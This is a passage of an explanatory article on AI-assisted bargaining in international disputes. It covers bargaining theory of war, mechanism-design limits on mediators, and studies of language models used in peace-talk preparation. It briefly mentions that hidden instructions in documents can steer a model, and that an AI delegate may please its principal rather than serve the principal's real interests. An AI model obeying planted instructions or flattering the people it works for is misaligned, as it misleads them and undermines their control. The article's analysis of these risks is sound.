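# AI-mediated bargaining in international disputes and arms control

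## Why states fail to settle and what software could do about it

AI-mediated bargaining is the use of artificial intelligence to help rival parties reach an agreement and keep it. In its simplest form between states, a diplomat asks a chatbot to summarise an opponent's past positions. More ambitiously, researchers have proposed software that would carry secret offers between governments, bargain for them, monitor whether they keep their promises and penalise the one that does not. Governments have begun to use AI to prepare for negotiations, but the rest exists mostly as theory, laboratory experiments and design sketches. Whether any of this could prevent a war or save an arms treaty depends on why negotiations between states break down.

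### The puzzle of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states go to war when some settlement should leave both sides better off. War destroys lives and wealth, and both governments know this before it starts. If they agreed beforehand to the division of territory that the fighting would produce, they would avoid those losses.

Suppose that states A and B dispute a province worth 1, which they can split in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and losses from the war are 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B on the same scale. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. A will take no share below 0.5, and B will take no share below 0.25, which leaves at most 0.75 for A. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75 leaves both better off than fighting. These two limits are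 set by the parties' reservation values, the worst settlement each would still prefer to no agreement. The settlements between the limits make up the bargaining range.

In general, if A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the costs, here 0.25, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Military superiority moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.95. The costs are measured relative to the value of what is at stake, so a state that cares a great deal about the province has a low cost even if it expects heavy casualties.

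The argument assumes that leaders do not like all-or-nothing gambles and that each state acts as a single rational player. Fearon deliberately set aside irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the harm. Dialogue Action's *AI & Peacebuilding* (2025), which grew out of round tables with mediators and technology firms, objects more broadly that parties to an armed conflict rarely weigh gains and losses so simply. It adds that a search for optimal terms can neglect the relationships a settlement depends on. This limits what software can do, since better terms are of little use to a leader who does not want to settle. But settlement should be easiest between rational states, and Fearon found two serious ways it can fail even there.

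### Private information

Each state knows things about its own strength, costs or limits that the other does not, and this private information can hide the bargaining range from both. Suppose B has quietly built a better army than A realises. B expects to win with probability 0.7, while A still puts its own chances at 0.6. A holds out for 0.5, but B now values war at 0.55 and will concede at most 0.45, so no split satisfies both. If the two governments pooled what they know, they would arrive at a single estimate and the range would reappear.

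Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much a decade of reform had improved their army. Fearon points out that telling the Russians this would not have helped. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

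States can also agree about who would win and still misjudge how much the other side minds fighting. Suppose again that A has a 0.6 chance of winning, but does not know whether B's losses from fighting would be 0.15 or only 0.05. B will accept a demand for 0.65 in either case, but will accept 0.75 only if its losses would be 0.15, and will otherwise fight. The larger demand gives A more on average whenever A thinks the higher losses are more than 60 per cent likely. If A is 80 per cent sure of them, it will make the larger demand and accept a one-in-five chance of a war that both sides would have given something up to avoid.

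A cannot learn B's true costs by asking, because if a tough answer earned B a smaller demand, B would give that answer whatever its costs were. Fearon proves that, in his model, such talk leaves the risk of war unchanged. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but Berlin had already discounted it. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and such acts can bring on the war.

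So the obstacle is the incentive to mislead, which more skilled negotiators do not remove. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise argues that general advances in AI may not by default solve bargaining failures between AI systems, because these failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability.

### Commitment problems

A deal can also fail when both sides know exactly which terms both would accept. In a commitment problem, a party would later gain by breaking the deal, and the other side knows this. Within a country, courts and police hold people to their contracts, but nobody does this for states.

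Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced several kinds of war to one cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Suppose the province yields benefits every year, and the earlier numbers are average shares over time. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but next year its chance will rise to 0.9 and stay there. A permanent split that gave A 0.6 would suit both sides better than fighting today. Once A is stronger, however, war will be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to it, so it will insist on at least that much and leave B with at most 0.2. Even if A sincerely promises to accept 0.6, nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. B can expect 0.25 from fighting now, so if it looks far enough ahead, it will attack before A's power grows.

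The states fight when the shift in power exceeds the total cost of war, as it does here (0.3 versus 0.25). Powell's condition has the same form. If fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize and A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, then sufficiently patient states fight when Δ(1 − d) > d. B fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. Fearon sees the same worry among leaders in Berlin in 1914, who watched Russia's army grow and could not have relied on any Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans.

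The same logic applies to surprise attack, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first. It also applies to strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where a concession itself strengthens the side that receives it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the logic to AI. If one state is about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI, a rival that is unsure whether that state would use the advantage against it may prefer to strike beforehand. Hidden intentions add to the problem created by the shift in power. Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists commitment problems among the current obstacles to reducing nuclear risk, in a year when New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired without a successor.

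Some issues seem impossible to divide, such as which of two princes will take a throne. Fearon allowed that an indivisible issue could in principle cause a war, but thought that states could usually even out the deal with money or concessions on other issues. Powell went further, arguing that the two states could hold a lottery for the whole prize. If A wins with probability 0.6, the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, more than the 0.5 and 0.25 they would get from war. But the loser may refuse to hand over the prize, which is again a commitment problem.

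Powell also warned against explaining every war as a misunderstanding. After a few years of fighting, the two sides usually understand each other's strength well, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. In 1939 Britain moved towards war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Software that gave Britain perfect information about his aims might only have led it to choose war sooner.

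### Language models and formal protocols

Proposals to help with these failures involve two very different kinds of software. One is the language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read, write and converse. It repeatedly estimates which piece of text should come next, and its developers train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. A negotiator can give it a draft treaty in ordinary language and ask what the other side will object to, even though nobody programmed it for that treaty. But its behaviour depends on a vast array of numbers learned in training rather than on written rules, and even an inspector with full access to those numbers cannot tell by reading them what the model will do in a new situation. The model may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, its false statements can be as fluent as its true ones, and a hidden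 instruction in a document can steer it.

A formal protocol, such as a sealed-bid auction, is a fixed set of rules that turns the parties' inputs into an outcome and that anyone can check before agreeing to it. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) built one to mediate conflict. Pairs of people had to share a resource, and each privately told a computer whether they were strong or weak. The computer then proposed a split or made no proposal, following rules that the experimenters had announced to everyone. People were more honest with the computer than with each other, but they reached peace no more often. Some players still lied or rejected the proposed split, even though they knew how the computer would use their answers.

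A protocol handles only the inputs its designers foresaw. It can compare two numbers, but it cannot assess whether a minister's speech amounts to a threat. A system can combine a language model that interprets such evidence with a fixed rule that determines what follows from it.

### Six roles, from advice to enforcement

The table lists six roles software could play in a negotiation, ordered from least to most authority. Several appear in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a collection of designs from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

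| Role | What the software does | Cause of failure it addresses | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Helps one government prepare | Poor knowledge of its own interests and options | Some secrecy towards whoever runs the software |
| Drafter | Proposes text to both sides | Good terms that nobody has thought of, including packages for "indivisible" issues | Control over the first wording |
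| Confidential go-between | Hears each side in private and suggests terms | Private information | Its secrets, to a third party |
| Delegate | Negotiates for one government, its principal | Missed deals; also commitment problems, if the principal cannot overrule it | Direct control over concessions |
| Monitor | Collects and judges evidence of compliance | Commitment problems that depend on hidden cheating | Privacy at its military sites |
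| Arbitrator or enforcer | Rules on a breach, or carries out the penalty | Commitment problems in general | The last word |

Advising is the easiest role for governments to accept from software, because it leaves every decision with them, but its effect on peace is less obvious. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models two states that escalate until one concedes or a disaster strikes both. Each is unsure how much it would gain by prevailing, and every amount from nothing up to the value of conceding safely is equally likely. The crisis ends peacefully with probability 0.80 if neither state learns what it would gain. This rises to 0.87 if both learn, because a state that discovers it has little to gain concedes early, and one concession is enough. But where the two sides start out unequal, better information for only one of them, such as an adviser might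 provide, can make peace less likely.

The go-between addresses the problem of private information directly, because a state that would never admit weakness to its rival might admit it to a third party. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) compare a mediator, who carries messages and suggests terms but cannot impose them, with an arbitrator, whose ruling the parties have agreed in advance to accept. In their model, the mediator prevents war just as often, provided that it keeps confidences and can commit to walking away in some cases. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the general risk of sharing secrets. Parties may need to share them to find an efficient deal, but they cannot credibly promise not to exploit what they learn. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes still gain by misreporting to an AI mediator, and that the security such a system would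 need in high-stakes talks is not yet possible.

With a delegate, the concern shifts to loyalty. Forethought lists making an AI system serve its principal's real interests, rather than please the principal in the short term, as an unsolved problem. A delegate that its own government cannot overrule might be more useful, since the rising state in Powell's account would gain from being able to bind itself. The rival would then have to believe that the government really could not overrule the delegate.

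Monitoring can shorten the time between a breach and its discovery, so that the other side can respond before the balance of power has shifted far. It cannot stop a state from wanting to cheat, and it can make the monitored state more vulnerable, because the sensors that count its missiles may also help an enemy target them. Forethought suggests using trusted AI intermediaries that would examine sensitive data without being able to pass it on to the other side.

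Only the last role gives states a power that can hold them to a bargain, which they now lack. Hörner and colleagues start from the fact that sovereign states recognise no third party to which they can credibly hand such power. If no one can enforce a ruling, the loser of the lottery can keep the prize. The speculative forum post *Freeing Thucydides* proposes giving this power to an AI that controls weapons. Forethought, writing about far more modest arbitration over contracts and payments, judges that a full version would need fairness and neutrality that are out of reach today. The case for fixed rules that both sides can check grows stronger as the AI gains authority, because a government can ignore bad advice from a language model but not a penalty it has handed over the means to impose.

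## Preparing for talks with a language model's advice

On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, who negotiates for Russia over the war in Ukraine, told journalists in Moscow that AI helps in preparing for international negotiations. He said a negotiator can upload data, ask what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then ask how the text could reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments. He added that a person must always check the output, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026).

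Dmitriev praised Russian models, but the news site АПН, in *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), was unsure whether he was referring to a Russian model, because he had recently described conversations about Russia with Grok, an American one. Whether the model is Russian or American matters because anyone who can read the government's questions about its negotiating position learns what it wants to change. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, describes a workshop where confidentiality was also a central worry for the more than 45 mediators and technology experts who attended.

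A delegation usually starts preparing by summarising the record and mapping each party's position. It can then compare past agreements, simulate the other side, and test and improve its own draft. A model's help is easiest to check in the early steps, where an official can compare its answer with a document. Its later help is harder to check because its value depends on how a foreign government would react.

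### Summarising the record and mapping positions

A language model can quickly turn a large negotiating record into a chronology, or a table with a row for each country and a column for each issue. The negotiation of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI involved 193 countries and generated 55,000 comments. Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, thought AI could have helped map where the countries stood and keep a record of their traditional positions. She was speaking at a session recorded in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), where Harvard's Belfer Center presented MOVE 37, a project to develop AI tools for diplomats. A model may also find things that a specialist has missed. Another speaker, Nandita Balakrishnan, recalled a mentor overturning her analysis with a single ten-year-old fact, which she thought AI could have found.

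The closest measurements come from legal work. Slides presented at UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations commission on international trade law, report that the best AI tool scored 94.8 per cent on questions about documents, against 70.1 per cent for lawyers. On summaries, AI scored 77.2 per cent and lawyers 50.3. The lawyers did better at marking up and revising contracts (79.7 per cent against 65.0) and at researching company filings (70.1 against 55.2). According to the slides, the mediation tasks with the best evidence for AI include reviewing documents, preparing chronologies and listing common and divergent positions, while the evidence on analysis and strategy is mixed.

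A diplomatic record is harder to read than a contract because governments sometimes mislead on purpose. Charlie Posniak of the Belfer Center named this misrepresentation as one of the main technical problems for AI in diplomacy. A table of positions may accurately list a government's statement that it "will never accept" a term, but as Fearon showed, a government that gains from sounding tough would say so whether or not it was true. A human has to judge which statements are bluffs. An official should also trace the most important entries back to the original passage, check its date and look for later statements that replaced it.

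Language models also make errors with specialist vocabulary. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked one system about "deterrence in the Arctic", meaning military rivalry there. The center's Benjamin Jensen recalled in Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* that the system took deterrence to mean law enforcement and speculated about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. That mistake is obvious, but a slightly wrong reading of "ceasefire" or "recognition" could go unnoticed and end up in a briefing.

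### Comparing past agreements

Few negotiators have read hundreds of peace agreements, but a language model can search them for clauses on a given problem. In February 2025, CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* tried this with the full texts of 333 agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine. The researchers used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant passages and then gives them to the model along with the question. This reduces invented answers, although the search can still miss a relevant passage and the model can misread one.

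The researchers asked the model what the agreements had in common, then what the articles said about Ukraine, and then what might block a settlement. The model identified security guarantees, monitoring and clear timetables, much as scholars of peace agreements do. Its answers also described a growing emphasis on human rights in agreements. The researchers checked this against published work and found a more complicated history, with growing pessimism since 2010 about including human rights in mediation.

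A clause can be common in signed agreements without being useful. Even if most agreements provide for monitoring, for example, that alone does not show that monitoring kept the peace. To find out, an analyst would have to compare agreements that lasted with those that collapsed, and account for some wars being easier to settle than others. A collection of signed texts also leaves out negotiations that failed to produce an agreement.

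Access to the texts of past agreements may be the main benefit for people outside foreign ministries. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2024) described Akord.ai, a chatbot that the charity Conflict Dynamics International built from 1,500 documents about Sudan, with a focus on past peace agreements. The charity designed it for young Sudanese who want to contribute to peacebuilding but know little about earlier talks.

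### Simulating the other side

A delegation can also ask a model to play its opponent. For CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* (October 2025), researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer survey questions about peace terms in the roles of national leaders. The model's information came mostly from news articles. The researchers asked each question 1,000 times, averaged the answers and compared the averages with a survey of human experts.

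Both the model and the experts predicted that Ukraine would stay out of NATO for now and refuse to legally recognize Russia's occupation. But compared with most of the experts, the model predicted much less flexibility from Moscow on Ukraine rebuilding its arms industry, and it treated Western companies' access to Ukrainian resources as close to a red line for Russia. It also predicted a harder Ukrainian position on territory.

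Asking the model 1,000 times evens out random variation between its answers but does not remove consistent bias. One possible source of bias is the news articles, which mostly report what governments say in public, so the model's estimate may reflect opening positions rather than final limits. The experts could be wrong too, since they do not know the Kremlin's reservation value either. A disagreement between the model and the experts is most useful as a question for intelligence analysts, who may have evidence that neither had.

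A country's name can also change a model's advice. Michigan Public reported in 2025 that CSIS researchers had put tens of thousands of questions about deterrence and crises to eight models. Some models chose force in fewer than 17 per cent of scenarios, others in up to 45 per cent. The models tended to recommend more aggressive policies to an imaginary diplomat from the United States, Britain or France, and de-escalation to one from Russia or China. A user can check for this bias by swapping the countries' names and leaving the rest of the scenario unchanged.

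Simulating a whole negotiation is harder, because each move affects the next. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) tested whether such simulations end as human negotiations do. Models from four families played an authority and several interested parties, each with private goals and red lines. Two scenarios concerned limits on banks' trading, and a third concerned whose electricity to cut first in an emergency. On each turn, one player could support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave. If issues remained open after fifteen turns, the authority would decide them.

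The models almost never settled, even when Andric switched on their reasoning modes, which let a model work through a problem privately before it answers. Of the 315 runs with reasoning on, 314 ended without agreement. Some of these runs still looked realistic. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning on produced varied moves, and its players softened their positions in 93 per cent of runs. No two of its fifteen runs followed the same path, but all ended without agreement.

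Andric's other tests count against the explanation that holding out was sensible because the players would lose nothing if the authority settled everything. Simple programs that followed textbook rules for making concessions reached agreement in most runs under the same deadline. So did the language models when each player kept short private notes on the concessions made and the issues still open. Giving them the same notes ready-made had no effect.

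Note-taking did not make the simulation realistic, however. With notes, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached a settlement in 43 of 45 runs, which Andric considers as implausible as constant failure. He modelled the scenarios on real American negotiations over regulations, which reach full consensus in about a third of cases. This comparison is rough, and peace talks may have a different rate, partly because no authority decides the open issues when the talks fail.

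Andric recommends judging a simulator by how its negotiations end. A delegation would run the same talks many times, count the outcomes and reject a simulator that almost always gives the same one. Reading a few lively transcripts would not reveal this fault. A simulator that passes could still produce a believable mix of outcomes for the wrong reasons, so the test is only a minimum requirement. It would suit the narrow scenario simulator that Atalan and colleagues recommend as a first pilot for mediators. Letting a model bargain for a real government, rather than only help it prepare, raises further problems.

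### Testing a draft

CSIS built its Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator to test possible settlements, as part of a project called Strategic Headwinds. According to The Economist's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals*, the team gave a language model a database of 374 peace agreements and ceasefires. The team also added media analyses, specialists' views on possible trade-offs and data from 45 experts who had played a strategy game in which Russia, Ukraine and their allies negotiated. A user enters preferences on territory, security, the economy and justice, and the model writes a draft agreement. The software scores how likely Russia, Ukraine, the United States and Europe are to find each part satisfactory, negotiable or unacceptable. CSIS gave the full version to government negotiators from Ukraine, the United States and Europe, but this does not show that it influenced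 the talks.

A simpler public version shows more clearly how the scoring works. In CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*, the researchers explain that they used AI to help pick out twenty possible terms from published peace proposals. Policy specialists and people close to the negotiations then gave two scores from 0 to 10 for each term and party:

- **Satisfaction**, which measures how well the term serves the party's main interests.
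- **Negotiability**, which measures how willing the party would be to compromise on it.

The researchers used a statistical model to allow for differences between the people giving the scores. A user builds a draft by choosing terms, such as the easing of Western sanctions or a peacekeeping force. A chart shows each party's satisfaction with the draft against the minimum below which that party would probably abandon the talks. If a party is below its minimum, an "optimise" button highlights terms that might help.

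In bargaining theory, each party's minimum is an estimate of its reservation value, and the drafts that satisfy all four parties are an estimate of the bargaining range. Outsiders made these estimates, so they may be wrong. If they put Russia's minimum at 4 and a draft gives Russia 5, the chart will show a workable deal, but Russia will reject it if its true minimum is 6. A careful user would vary the minimums and scores to see whether the draft still satisfies all four parties.

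The value of one term can also depend on another. Ukraine would lose less by giving up NATO membership if the same agreement included binding defence treaties with Western states. CSIS's *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* lists both terms, but a fixed score for each cannot show how one changes the value of the other, so negotiators have to judge the package as a whole.

A language model can test a text more freely, as Dmitriev suggested, and the CSIS researchers tried something similar for Ukraine. In their February 2025 study, they asked a model for three peace agreements of increasing ambition. The most ambitious required Russia to withdraw all its troops, but also committed Ukraine and Russia to defend each other. When the researchers asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, the model removed the defence pact and allowed Ukraine to join NATO later. It also kept Ukraine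 "nonaligned", which CSIS could not reconcile with NATO membership.

After each revision, a person has to reread the whole text, including clauses nobody asked the model to change. The researchers found the drafts vague about how anyone would monitor a ceasefire or verify compliance. If a negotiator asks the model to improve a draft for one side without saying what the other side would accept, the revision can fall outside the bargaining range. The negotiator could also ask the model which changes the other government is most likely to reject, then check the answer with people who know that government.

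### How good the advice is

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on negotiation and conflict resolution, asked six language models for advice on three scenarios based on real conflicts in Syria, Sudan and Mexico (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025, *AI on the Frontline*). It collected the answers on 26 June 2025. Two independent teams of five IFIT researchers rated each answer from 0 to 10 on ten aspects of good practice, including establishing the facts carefully and disclosing the risks. The average total score was about 27 out of 100.

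In August 2025, IFIT added a paragraph to the prompt instructing the models to follow basic conflict resolution practices before giving advice. Reviewers scored twelve answers without knowing which model wrote each. They gave 10 points for a "strong yes" on a criterion, 5 for a yes, 0 for a no and −5 for a "strong no". Totals could range from −50 to 100, so they are not directly comparable with the July scores. IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025) concluded that simple instructions could reduce the main weaknesses, but that the models were still not ready to give reliable advice.

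IFIT repeated the original test a year later with the same three scenarios and the current versions of the six products. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reported that the average score rose to 37.1, but no model reached the pass mark of 50.

| Model | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
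| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |

Gemini fell from first place to fifth, so a product's good result one year is weak evidence that it will do well the next. Because there were only three scenarios, small differences between the models may also be due to chance.

The scores measure whether an answer follows professional practice, not whether the advice would lead to a settlement. Professional practice still matters, because a plan based on the wrong facts can put people in danger. But a model can learn to ask the right questions and list the risks and still have poor judgement. The August 2025 result may not show better judgement, because the added instructions called for the same kind of practice that the reviewers rewarded. Still, adding a paragraph to the prompt takes a user almost no effort.

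The models in the 2025 study were also free versions, according to IFIT's published dataset. A foreign ministry could pay for a stronger model, give it confidential files and write detailed instructions, so the scores may understate the quality of the advice it would get. The scores are more relevant to local peacemakers, who, according to IFIT, increasingly use AI for advice and may have only the free versions.

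### The language of the question

A Russian official and a Ukrainian official who ask the same model the same question may get different answers because they ask in different languages. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, measured this effect in versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. He wrote ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine, each with one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian framing. In one pair, the first statement blamed the war on NATO's expansion and the second blamed it on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model rated its agreement with every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, giving 67,200 responses in total.

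Chupilkin scored the models by subtracting their average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from their average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, which gives a scale from −100 (most pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (most pro-Russian). The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but much more so in Ukrainian (−70.49) than in Russian (−44.97). They scored −42.72 in Mandarin Chinese and leaned least in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, at −27.31. Poor understanding of a less common language could pull scores towards zero, but it is less likely to explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian.

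Chupilkin matched the scores to countries by official language and found that countries whose languages drew more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 on his scale). The models may have absorbed each side's account of the war from their training texts, although Chupilkin did not trace particular statements to their sources. Such differences between languages can arise even if nobody has deliberately poisoned the training data.

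A delegation can check for this by asking an important question in its own language, the other side's language and a third. If the answers differ, officials should go back to the documents, because neither the majority answer nor the average is reliably right. Chupilkin measured agreement with fixed statements, so his results do not show how much the language would change a draft treaty or a recommended concession. A delegation could make the same comparison with its own text to help estimate that effect.

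## Finding out what each side would accept

A delegation can only estimate the other side's limit, however well it prepares. A go-between can ask each side for its reservation value in confidence, check whether the two values leave a bargaining range, and tell the parties whether a deal is possible without disclosing either number. Diplomats have long relied on people for this. Henry Kissinger's efforts in the Middle East in the early 1970s popularised shuttle diplomacy, in which a mediator meets each side separately. Hörner and colleagues cite figures showing that third parties mediated 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46 per cent from 1990 onwards.

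A computer can compare two numbers instantly. The difficulty is that each side can gain by giving it the wrong number.

### Why sealed offers miss deals

Economists usually study this problem using a sale. Suppose a seller's lowest acceptable price and a buyer's highest are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own price. Both send a sealed offer to a computer. If the buyer's offer is higher, they trade at the midpoint between the two offers. Otherwise, the seller keeps the object.

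A buyer that would pay up to 0.8 can gain by offering less, even if the seller always asks for the lowest price it would accept. If the buyer offers 0.8, it trades 80 per cent of the time at an average price of 0.6, for an expected gain of 0.16. If it offers 0.53, it trades only 53 per cent of the time, but the average price falls to 0.4 and the expected gain rises to 0.21. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than the lowest price it would accept.

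Each side will expect the other to shade its offer too. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) discuss an equilibrium of this game, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The seller offers two-thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus 1/12. A buyer with a value of 0.8 offers about 0.62. If the seller's value is 0.5, it asks for about 0.58 and they trade at 0.6. If the seller's value is 0.6, it asks for 0.65 and they do not trade, although any price between 0.6 and 0.8 would have suited both.

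In this equilibrium, the buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. That happens in 28 per cent of cases, although the buyer values the object more in 50 per cent. The missed deals are the less valuable ones, so the two sides still get about 84 per cent of the possible gains. But this procedure misses the deals where the bargaining range is narrow and hard to find, which are the ones where a go-between is most useful.

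A program could remove the incentive to lie by shading the offers itself. It would ask both sides for their true values and arrange a trade only if the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 1/4, at the price the sealed offers would have produced. Each side would do best by reporting truthfully, which makes the procedure incentive compatible, but it would miss the same deals that the sealed offers miss. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other rules would achieve larger average gains in this example if either side can refuse to take part.

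Their proof relies on the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of a negotiation, the parties could get the same result by giving their true values to a program that then does what they would have done. So to show that no negotiation can achieve something, it is enough to show that no truthful procedure can.

### A limit on every procedure

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem extends this result beyond the uniform example. It concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each side's value is independent of the other's and can fall anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap. Both sides care only about their average gain, measured in money. Under these conditions, no procedure can meet all four of the following requirements:

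- Each party does best by reporting truthfully if the other does.
- Each party, knowing its own value, expects to lose nothing by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.
- The parties trade whenever the buyer values the object more, and only then.

The reason is that the payments needed to keep both sides honest leave a shortfall. Suppose the seller's value is 0.5 and the buyer's is 0.8. The simplest way to stop the buyer from understating its value is to charge it 0.5, the lowest figure it could have reported and still bought the object. By the same logic, the seller should receive 0.8, the highest figure it could have reported and still sold. An outsider then has to supply the missing 0.3. In the uniform example, the outsider would have to contribute 1/6 on average, as much as the two sides together would gain from trading.

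A go-between that seeks to profit from the trade does even worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that a broker who controls the only channel between the two sides would earn most by allowing a trade only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 1/2, which happens in one case in eight. Governments should therefore be wary of a software company that takes a share of each deal's value.

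The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, each equally likely, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade and gives nobody a reason to lie. The assumption about money matters too. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) show that perfect trade is possible if the parties' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information. In a later version, they add that it is also possible if the parties dislike risk enough, and that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. A government that dreads a breakdown in talks may likewise hesitate to risk a tough offer. Even where the theorem's conditions hold and no method can guarantee every worthwhile deal, a go-between could still find many of them.

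### When the alternative is war

A state that dislikes a settlement can fight even after it has seen the terms, and those terms may reveal how strong its rival is. Fey and Ramsay adapt the theory to this situation in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*. Because war is costly, some peaceful split always suits both states in their model, whereas a buyer and seller may have no price that suits them both. But whether a procedure can guarantee peace depends on what the states are hiding from each other.

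Suppose both sides agree that state A has a 60% chance of winning a war over a disputed province, and only their costs of fighting are secret. Both should then accept a split that gives A 60% of the province and B 40%, because each gets the share it could expect to win in a war and avoids the losses. This holds whatever their costs are, so the mediator does not need to ask about them.

This safe procedure has a drawback for a state that is willing to fight. Fey and Ramsay prove that if either side's costs of war might be close to zero, a procedure can always prevent war only if a state expects the same settlement however much it minds fighting. A state can therefore profit from its resolve only by risking war. In the first section's example, A was 80 per cent sure that B's losses from war would be high, and demanding 0.75 was worth 0.7 to A on average. A would have to give that up to accept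 a safe 0.6.

Hidden military strength is a harder problem. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well its army would respond to a surprise attack on two fronts. To guarantee peace, a bargaining procedure has to offer each state terms it would accept even if it were secretly at its strongest. A weaker state can then get the same terms by pretending to be strong.

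Suppose A at its strongest would estimate its chance of winning at 0.75 and B at its strongest would estimate its own at 0.6. War would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15, so A must expect at least 0.65 from a settlement and B at least 0.45. Together they need 1.10, but the whole province is worth only 1, so no procedure can guarantee peace. An outside power could make a guarantee possible by adding benefits worth 0.10, perhaps as aid. In general, no procedure can guarantee peace without outside help if the two sides' most optimistic estimates add up to more than 1 plus the total cost of war.

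### What a confidential mediator can add

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) proves that a mediator cannot make peace more likely than direct talks would when the secret is a state's costs or resolve and the mediator knows only what the parties tell it. In the paper's example, B would lose either 0.1 or 0.5 from war, and only B knows which. If the mediator passes on what B reports, A will demand 0.4 less after a report of the smaller loss than after a report of the larger one, so B will claim the smaller loss even when its loss would be the larger one. If the mediator keeps the report to itself, B has no reason to lie, but A learns nothing and makes the same demand it would have made without a mediator. The result holds whichever side the mediator favours.

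A mediator with its own evidence can do more. In 1990 Robert Gates, an American envoy, used intelligence and war games to convince Indian and Pakistani leaders that neither country would benefit from war. Fey and Ramsay also cite estimates by the political scientist Burcu Savun that mediation has a 39.7% chance of success when the mediator has a lot of independent information, and a 1.4% chance when it has none. Savun measured information by the mediator's diplomatic missions, trade and alliances with the parties. These also give a mediator influence, so information may not explain the whole difference. Still, an AI mediator that could analyse satellite images would have information beyond what the parties had told it.

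Hörner and colleagues find that confidentiality alone can help when states keep their strength secret, rather than their costs. In their model, the mediator sometimes makes the same proposal to different pairs of states, so a strong state cannot tell from the proposal whether its opponent is weak.

A numerical example shows how this works. Two states dispute a prize worth 1, which a war would reduce to 0.7. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state would defeat a weak one and take the whole 0.7, while two equal states would end up with 0.35 each. Both states privately report their strength to the mediator, which follows these rules:

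- **Both weak:** It proposes an equal split.
- **One strong and one weak:** It proposes 0.7 for the strong state and 0.3 for the weak one in 62.5 per cent of cases, and an equal split in the rest.
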